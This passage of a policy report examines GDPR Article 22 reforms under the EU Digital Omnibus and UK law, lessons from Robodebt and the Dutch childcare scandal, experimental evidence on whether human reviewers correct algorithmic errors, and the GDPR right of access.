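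Finally, human involvement determines which rules apply. A controller that can show meaningful human involvement avoids several protections, including the GDPR's express duty to explain a system's logic. Critics therefore oppose both lowering the standard for involvement and widening the cases in which software may decide alone.

### The Digital Omnibus

The argument became prominent in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it presented as simplification. Article 22 of the GDPR opens with a right not to be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated. The proposal would replace that opening with a rule permitting such decisions on any of the existing grounds of contract, law or explicit consent. It would also allow a solely automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even where a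 human could have made it.

Suppose the lender receives 40 applications a week, few enough for two loan officers to read. On a strict reading of the present law, the lender would struggle to show that automation is necessary, because the officers could do the work. Under the proposal, their availability would not matter, so the lender would no longer need to justify leaving people out of the original decision. A refused applicant could still obtain human intervention afterwards, because the Commission kept that safeguard, but would have to ask for it.

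EDRi objects that this makes the necessity test circular, because a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that it needs them. EDRi expects this to matter most in areas such as recruitment, credit and insurance, where companies can plausibly argue that they operate on too large a scale for human decisions. It also predicts that human intervention would become a formality in practice, because people who review complex systems after the event often lack the information, time or authority to change much. The proposal would not lower the legal standard for intervention, but it could increase the number of decisions for which people need it.

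The Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees and consumers, makes a similar case in AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). It warns that the new wording "opens the floodgates" to automated decisions about contracts, and wants to keep the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as they are. It argues that controllers in employment cases should still have to consider whether less intrusive processing would achieve the same purpose.

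AK Europa also criticises the procedure. The Commission treated the changes as technical and did not carry out a full impact assessment, which in the Chamber's view could lead a court to annul the resulting law. Without one, it is hard to say how many decisions would move from people to software. According to Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, a later study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights, and the package would also give controllers new grounds for refusing access requests.

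Business groups welcomed the new contract wording as a clarification, and there is a good argument for it. A human could in principle make almost any decision that software makes. If that always meant automation was unnecessary, the contract exception would almost never apply, and companies would have to rely on consent, which many people give without reading the terms. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the wording the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Barczentewicz writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that believes data protection authorities have interpreted the GDPR far too broadly and that changes must be in its binding text to restrain them.

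The present test is less rigid than this dispute suggests, because scale can already make automation necessary. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. However, the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that processing under the GDPR's general contract ground must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative.

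The Commission's explanatory recital 38 keeps part of that comparison. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the less intrusive one, but it need not consider whether a person could decide instead.

Whether automation is necessary depends largely on who defines the service. A shop that offers credit at the till within ten seconds needs automation, because a loan officer could not study each request in that time. If the service is defined simply as "credit", the customer could wait until the next day. EDRi wants regulators to be able to insist on this broader definition, but under the Commission's wording the shop could rely on the narrower one.

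### From the Council's drafts to Parliament

The Council, which represents the member states, initially rejected the change, deleting both the amendment to Article 22 and recital 38 in its first compromise draft in February 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged the negotiators not to reopen the article.

By May the clarification was back in a weaker form, and EDRi had lost part of what it gained in February. According to Barczentewicz, the draft of 21 May kept the Commission's broader rewrite of the article but restored the words "right not to be subject". This preserved the prohibition in principle that the Court of Justice had recognised in the SCHUFA case. The sentence about contracts now appeared only in recital 38. Recitals explain an EU law and can influence how courts read it, but they do not bind as articles do. A lender could still cite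 recital 38 to argue that having loan officers available does not rule out automation.

Barczentewicz also complains that the draft would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, specify criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. But Article 70(1)(f) of the GDPR already gives the Board a very similar task, so this may change little.

The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The mandate probably keeps the May approach to Article 22, although the published summaries do not confirm this. White's overview covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The last-minute revisions in June, listed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), concerned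 other provisions. Ambassadors failed to agree on a text on 7 October. Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that the later changes strengthened trade secret protection and added a report on the burden for small companies.

Some businesses wanted more simplification of the GDPR. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), says the Omnibus took a step in entirely the wrong direction when the Council retreated from simplifying the rules.

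Talks between the Council and Parliament can start only when Parliament has a position. Two committees share responsibility for the file. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) leads for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats leads for the civil liberties committee. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's negotiations paused after a conflict within the EPP, the largest group.

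Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament's position is due in February 2027. The EU's heads of government had called for agreement on all pending Omnibus packages by the end of 2026, but that is no longer realistic for this one. Parliament could still try to restore the Commission's wording on contracts, as Barczentewicz hopes, or remove it from the recital as well.

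### Objections to the UK reform

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed, because controllers there no longer need a special ground to automate most significant decisions. The debate began in 2021, when a government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended removing Article 22 from the UK GDPR. Most respondents to a government consultation opposed the idea, and ministers later chose to rewrite the article and keep a right to human intervention.

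The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group opposed the rewrite while Parliament was considering the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They argued that it would make automated decisions the norm and leave the people affected to find and challenge the bad ones. They also criticised ministers' power to declare by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, because Parliament cannot amend such regulations as it could a bill.

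The government argued that the old rules were unclear and discouraged organisations from using automation responsibly. Its supporters can also point out that the new safeguards cover more decisions, including those authorised by statute.

The value of those safeguards depends heavily on how many people use them. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 out of 1,000 loan applicants, and 10 of the 100 ask for human intervention. Even if the loan officer corrects all ten decisions, 90 wrong refusals remain. If an officer had reviewed every application before the decisions took effect, all 100 would have had some chance of correction, but the lender would have had to pay someone to read 1,000 files. Automation is attractive because it avoids that expense. Critics therefore do not regard intervention on request as an adequate substitute for a limit on automation.

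The restriction on special category data does not answer this objection, because the lender's formula uses no such data and can still do serious harm.

### Would a human have stopped Robodebt?

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed human checks to pursue far more supposed welfare debts. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Previously, a compliance officer investigated a mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, software sent the person a request for an explanation. If they did not reply with the right evidence, the software spread their annual income evenly over the period of employment on record, often the whole year, and calculated a debt.

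This method fails for people with irregular work. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Their annual income was A$26,000. If the software spreads it over all 26 fortnights, they appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they claimed benefits. An officer who checked the dates with the employer would have found the mistake.

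In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Proper checks would have prevented many of these debts, but only if officers had gathered evidence of income for each fortnight. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, which an annual average could not prove. An officer told to accept the average would have confirmed the same debt. Performance targets already discouraged staff from correcting notices.

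People with more authority also raised concerns. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme until late 2019. Carney could set aside the debt before him but could not stop the agency from sending the same demand to others. Human intervention in individual cases was not enough without a way to halt the system.

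### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is a harder case for supporters of human intervention, because officials took part throughout. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for closer examination. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the authority did not tell them the reasons for those scores.

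These officials knew that the system had flagged a parent as suspicious, but not that the parent's nationality had contributed to the score, so they could not discount it. A harmless gap in the paperwork could then seem to confirm the suspicion. Giving the officials the reasons behind the score might have exposed the discrimination much earlier.

However, it would not have changed the repayment rule. The authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of a small shortfall. A parent who had received €12,000 but could not prove they had paid the last €300 of their own contribution might have to return all €12,000. Officials applied this rule, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the administration in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice",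 2020). The government resigned in January 2021.

The judges had independence, legal training, access to the case file and the power to overturn the demands. They would satisfy almost any test of meaningful human review, yet for years they thought the law required the harsh result. A human can notice that a rule does not suit the facts but may still apply it, or may believe there is no choice. The Dutch case therefore gives little support to the claim that human judgment is inherently more merciful than software. It does support the narrower claim that a reviewer who does not know why the software flagged someone cannot correct its bias.

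### Accuracy, contest or design instead?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by American public bodies. Huq considers four possible justifications and concludes that none of them supports such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to reason about individuals, and harmful effects on society. People, like automated systems, judge by resemblance to past cases. A loan officer who distrusts applicants who move house often may be applying a cruder version of the lender's formula that nobody can inspect.

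Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if it assigns 1,000 people a 20% risk of default, about 200 of them should default. Huq's proposed right would also include due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce it in court.

Statistical calibration alone would not help the loan applicant. The model could be right about the 1,000 people as a group, even though this applicant is among them only because of someone else's missed payment. A person or procedure has to consider the new evidence. Huq's broader right could include such a procedure, but it would probably need a human with the power to change the outcome when nobody had foreseen the error. Huq's argument is stronger against the claim that people generally make better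 decisions, especially since experiments have found reviewers following wrong advice.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban would make contesting a decision the core right. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), they draw on the American tradition of due process, under which people can challenge certain decisions against them. The GDPR includes a right to contest but gives little detail on how it should work. Kaminski and Urban classify possible models for contesting decisions by whether the law prescribes detailed steps or sets only a general standard, and by whether it offers just a procedure or also gives people substantive grounds on which to win.

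Three of the Uber drivers in Amsterdam received messages that did not specify what they had done. A reviewer could have reopened their files, but the drivers would not have known which accusation to answer. Human intervention means that someone looks at the decision again, whereas a right to contest can require the organisation to state its case, listen to the reply and give reasons. But if software also judges the challenge, a driver can win only on grounds that the software's designers anticipated, so contest needs human intervention in difficult cases. The stronger lesson from Kaminski and Urban is that the law should spell out what the human has to do.

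Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that individual rights can do so much. Their *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) mainly warns against relying on a right to explanation, but much of its argument applies to human intervention too. Most people have little time or expertise to pursue their rights, and a single complaint may not reveal that a system treats a whole group badly. Edwards and Veale see more promise in the parts of the GDPR that shape a system before it is used, such as data protection by design, impact assessments and certification.

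Robodebt partly supports them. If the government had acted on the legal doubts in 2014, it could have avoided hundreds of thousands of unlawful claims at a lower cost than reviewing each case. But it went ahead despite the warning. Controls on design need someone outside the organisation who can enforce them. Even a well-designed lending system will also sometimes attach a payment to the wrong tenant.

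EDRi regards Article 22 as a limit on where organisations may use automation at all, as well as a source of individual rights, so it would also reject a sharp contrast between the article and design. A lender that must show why it needs to make decisions without human involvement has to consider this before it builds its system. If the contract test no longer depended on whether a human could decide, Article 22 would lose some of its influence at the design stage, which is where Edwards and Veale most want the law to apply.

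## Does human review correct the machine's errors?

Human reviewers correct some of a machine's errors, but they accept many others and sometimes reverse correct outcomes. In the Robodebt and Dutch childcare cases, reviewers could not stop the system, or did not know why it had flagged someone. Experiments can remove both obstacles by giving reviewers the final say and showing them how the machine reached its advice, but the results are still mixed.

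### Automation bias and selective adherence

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake the bias produces. A loan officer makes an error of commission by refusing an applicant because of a low score when their payslips plainly show they can repay. The officer makes an error of omission by missing a forged payslip because the software did not flag it.

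The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two explanations for the bias. People may overlook signs that the output is wrong, or they may think the system's judgment is better than their own. The bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice even when it is right, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. In *selective adherence*, they follow the advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it does not. A loan officer who distrusts young men might accept every low score given to a young man but look for reasons to excuse low scores for other people. This officer would regularly override the system, yet the review would make lending less fair.

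### How review can add errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers check every case and reverse 40% of the wrong outcomes and 3% of the right ones. They fix 200 errors but introduce 285 new ones (3% of the 9,500 right outcomes). Together with the 300 errors they missed, this leaves 585 errors, more than the system made on its own.

Right outcomes outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals does a lot of damage. Review reduces the total number of errors only if:

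Share of right outcomes reversed < share of wrong outcomes reversed × (wrong outcomes ÷ right outcomes)

In this example the limit is 40% × 500 ÷ 9,500, or about 2.1%. If the system made only 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the limit would fall to about 0.4%. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for people to improve on it by checking every case.

Now suppose the organisation reviews a case only when someone asks. There are 550 requests, and the system wrongly decided 150 of those cases. The same reviewers fix only 60 of the original 500 errors and overturn 12 correct decisions, which leaves 452 errors. Review now helps, because more than a quarter of the cases they review are wrong, compared with one in twenty before. Of the remaining errors, 350 are in cases where nobody asked for a review, 90 are in cases where the reviewers wrongly upheld the outcome, and 12 are new.

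These totals count every error equally, which may be wrong. People mostly ask for review of refusals, so in most of the 12 spoiled cases someone would receive a loan or benefit they should not have had. A welfare agency might reasonably accept several small overpayments to keep one family from losing its rent money. If so, even 585 errors could be better than the original 500, depending on who bears them.

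The rates of 40% and 3% are assumptions. Studies of real reviewers suggest that both can be much worse.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest experiments on professional reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

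About a third of the professionals chose without software. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left out both characteristics. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade.

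The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following the model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

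The advice still influenced the professionals' choices overall. Without software, they tended to favour women. Those who saw the fair model's grades did not, and those who saw the generic model's grades discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. A European Commission (2025) summary of the study concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

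In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants screened applicants for a range of jobs, choosing three of five candidates to interview in each round. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* adds that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and that participants made their first choice without advice. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased suggestions that the researchers had simulated.

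Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time, HR Dive reports. The experiment resembles common practice, since 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in a survey cited by the university that they did not reject applicants without human review.

The difference between the two experiments probably has to do with what participants had at stake. The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the software break the tie. Each choice was also defensible on its own. The discrimination became visible only when the researchers compared many choices, which a recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time cannot do.

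Neither study strongly supports the idea that software makes prejudiced reviewers worse. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals' stated preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices by about the same amount with or without a model. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023), an earlier Dutch study, tested directly for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. Participants saw predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in one experiment they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from software or a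 person.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the selective adherence. They had run this version shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of officials unaware of the scandal.

### Advice from language models

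Language models make review harder because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects caseworkers who help people claim benefits. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

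Caseworkers in the control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, answered 76% correctly, so they would have done much better by copying the chatbot's answers. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hardest questions right.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, the control group's accuracy was 38%, and seeing a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers who would probably have known the right answer gave it up when the chatbot suggested a wrong one.

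The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy. These caseworkers advise claimants rather than decide claims, and only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Officials who specialise in one benefit might do better. But the result should concern any organisation that relies on its staff to notice when a system has become unreliable.

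People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. For some participants, the model always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

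In another of the experiments, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The first experiment used psychology students, who had little to lose by being wrong. A benefits official has more reason to be careful, but often has no way to find out whether a refusal was correct.

### Does expertise help?

Experienced reviewers seem to resist wrong advice better than novices, although they still follow much of it. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

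Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. That last figure is close to the 40% of wrong suggestions that the reviewers of the 10,000 cases were assumed to resist.

Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. The advice moved their answer across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The study reports the 38 new errors as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate cannot be compared directly with the radiologists' figures, which cover only wrong suggestions, because the 560 assessments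 include those in which the AI was right.

Military training may have a similar effect to medical experience. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not appear to make them more willing to accept correct advice. A reviewer who is good at rejecting incorrect advice may still change many correct outcomes to incorrect ones.

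### Are people and software better together?

Lawmakers often hope that a person and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was small, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, meaning that the gap between the two averages was 0.23 times the typical spread of the results.

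The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In one experiment, people classifying birds scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%.

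Trials with doctors have since produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the AI alone.

This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, because organisations have most reason to automate tasks that software does well. But average accuracy is not enough to judge whether review corrects errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw the same facts about applicants that the generic model used, so they could not discover, for example, that a missed payment belonged to a previous tenant. A reviewer who can ask the applicant about the record can get information that the system lacks, and experiments that exclude such information cannot measure how much it helps.

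### Reviewers at work

Evidence from workplaces is scarcer, and two well-known cases had conflicting results. The Polish job-centre advisers could override the algorithm's categories but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital rights organisation Panoptykon Foundation. Lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the system was objective seem to have contributed.

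Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more willing to disagree with the machine. They used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

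The hotline workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had reason to doubt a score that did not fit what they knew. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percentage points with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and both concern a single county, but they show that reviewers can correct a system's errors in ordinary work.

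In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies, Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies may therefore do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting the blame to the staff who use them. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

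The later experiments by Gaudeul, Wilson, Gosciak and their colleagues mostly support Green's doubts about what reviewers can do. The Allegheny findings suggest that these doubts do not apply everywhere, which strengthens the case for testing each review arrangement.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Many organisations know how often their staff change a system's output, and may offer this figure as proof of meaningful review. In the example with 10,000 cases, the reviewers who checked everything reversed 485 outcomes, an override rate of 4.85%. Two other teams could have the same rate and very different results:

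| | Skilled team | Team in the example | Team reversing cases at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcomes reversed, out of 500 | 450 | 200 | 24 |
| Right outcomes reversed, out of 9,500 | 35 | 285 | 461 |
| Override rate | 4.85% | 4.85% | 4.85% |
| Errors left | 85 | 585 | 937 |

The rate also depends on which cases reach the reviewers. When people had to ask for review, the same team, checking the same system, changed 72 of 550 outcomes, or about 13%. The rate differed because the people who asked were more likely to have received a wrong decision.

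An override rate is more informative when the organisation knows how often its system is wrong, because it can then work out the most errors reviewers could have corrected. Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the Polish algorithm, but if it misclassified 5% of jobseekers, advisers who changed only 0.6% of categories could have fixed at most 12% of those errors, even if every change was right. Similarly, if reviewers reverse 20% of the outcomes of a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, at least three-quarters of their reversals must be mistakes.

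Frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers are protecting people from a system's bias. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the generic model's advice, but women still did worse than when the professionals chose without advice. An organisation would have to compare final outcomes for men and women to notice this.

To find out whether review works, an organisation needs to know what share of wrong outcomes its staff reverse, and what share of right ones. It could ask experts to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. The sample must include cases that reviewers left unchanged, because those contain the errors they missed. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of its errors, so planting known errors among test cases may take less work.

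Experts sometimes disagree on the correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a recruiter who oversees a hiring system. The system's developer may define fairness with a statistical measure, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and a court's judgment. If the recruiter accepts the system's recommendation, it may be unclear whether this was automation bias or a reasonable decision. Test results are more convincing for questions with a factual answer, such as whose missed payment is on file.

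### What makes review better?

The evidence is strongest for feedback. Jones and colleagues experimentally varied whether people were told the correct answers, and only those who were told learned to distrust the unhelpful model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included experimental conditions with feedback on outcomes, and in those conditions combinations of people and AI tended to do better, especially if people also saw explanations of the AI's advice. This result is only a correlation, since none of these papers compared people with and without feedback.

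Feedback is hard to provide on many of the decisions that Article 22 covers. A lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Its loan officers may never discover a wrong refusal unless the applicant challenges it. Professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained about this lack of feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. Test cases with known answers could provide some of this feedback.

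The Allegheny study is good evidence that independent information helps reviewers correct the machine's errors, although the Allegheny staff differed from the Polish advisers in several other ways. Output that is easy to check also seems to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

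Explaining the score helps less. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and Berger and colleagues found negative results for human and machine together when people had explanations without feedback. *AI Consilium* summarises another study, in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only where checking the output was easier than doing the whole task.

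Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's output also reduces over-reliance, according to the experiments that *Trusting the Tool* cites. Some over-reliance remains, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and wrong advice still changed their minds. Deciding first also requires a person to do the full assessment, which removes much of the saving from automation.

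Experiments reveal little about how much a reviewer's authority helps, because they normally let every participant make the final decision. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had full authority and still did not prevent discrimination.

There is little direct evidence on how time and workload affect human review. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, although their errors seemed to become larger. The sample was too small for firm conclusions. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers took about as long per question with a chatbot (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds), so they spent little or no extra time checking its suggestions. More time may help only if reviewers have something to check and a reason to check it.

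Working conditions may also have affected the results of a trial with unemployment-benefit officials in Colorado. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Officials who used it produced much better questions than those in the agency's past records, but no better than those of colleagues in the same trial who worked without it. The unaided officials must therefore also have improved on past practice, perhaps because they had fewer interruptions or took more care knowing that specialists would grade their work.

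## What can people find out about the data used on them?

The independent information that helps reviewers often comes from the person affected, but people can't point out a mistake in their file until they have seen the file. The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR lets them obtain their own data and the main facts about how it is used.

A request is normally free, and the person does not have to give a reason. The controller has one month to answer, and can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

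### What a reply must contain

The controller must first confirm whether it is using the person's data at all. If so, Article 15 requires it to supply the following:

| Item | What the lender might tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Copy of the data | Income €36,000, one missed payment, moved within the past year, score 503 |
| Purpose | Deciding on a loan application |
| Categories | Income, payment history, address history, credit score |
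| Recipients | The credit agency to which it reported the application |
| Storage period | One year after the refusal, or the criteria for setting the period |
| Source | The credit agency that supplied the missed payment |
| Rights | Correction, erasure, restriction, objection and complaint to the regulator |
| Automated decisions | That software decided, with meaningful information about its logic |

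The last item overlaps with the duty to explain a decision, and trade secrets cause most of the disputes about that duty. The EU's Court of Justice has clarified several of the other items.

In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a man asked an Austrian credit agency for a copy of his data and received a summary. The Court ruled that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. The person can obtain extracts from documents or databases, or even whole documents, if they need them to exercise their rights effectively. The loan applicant would need the entry itself, not just a summary saying "payment history: one negative entry", to see whose payment it was.

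In *RW v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal service had told a man only what kinds of organisation received his data, such as advertisers, IT companies and charities. The Court held that the person asking can choose to be told the actual recipients, although Article 15 seems to allow a controller to give only categories, because it mentions "recipients or categories of recipient". If asked, the controller must name the recipients unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Someone who finds a mistake in their file can therefore find out who else may be relying on it.

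A person who learns the storage period may find that the controller should already have deleted some of their data. In two further cases about SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the Court ruled that a credit agency may not keep records of a person's discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register does. The German register deleted these entries after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years.

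The duty to name the source is weaker because it covers only "available" information. If a lender never recorded where it got a wrong detail, the applicant may be unable to trace the error.

UK law has nearly the same list, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 entitles people only to what the controller can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search.

### Supplied, observed, bought and inferred data

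The applicant typed their income into the lender's form, so they know that figure, but they may know much less about the other data in the file. Organisations also collect data by observing people, for example when a ride-hailing app records a driver's location and how often they decline trips. They buy or receive data from others, such as the credit agency's record of the missed payment. They also infer new data from what they have, including scores, risk categories and predictions.

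The right of access covers all of these if the data relates to an identifiable person. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, controllers should therefore disclose the data used to build a profile, the profile itself and the segments they have placed the person in.

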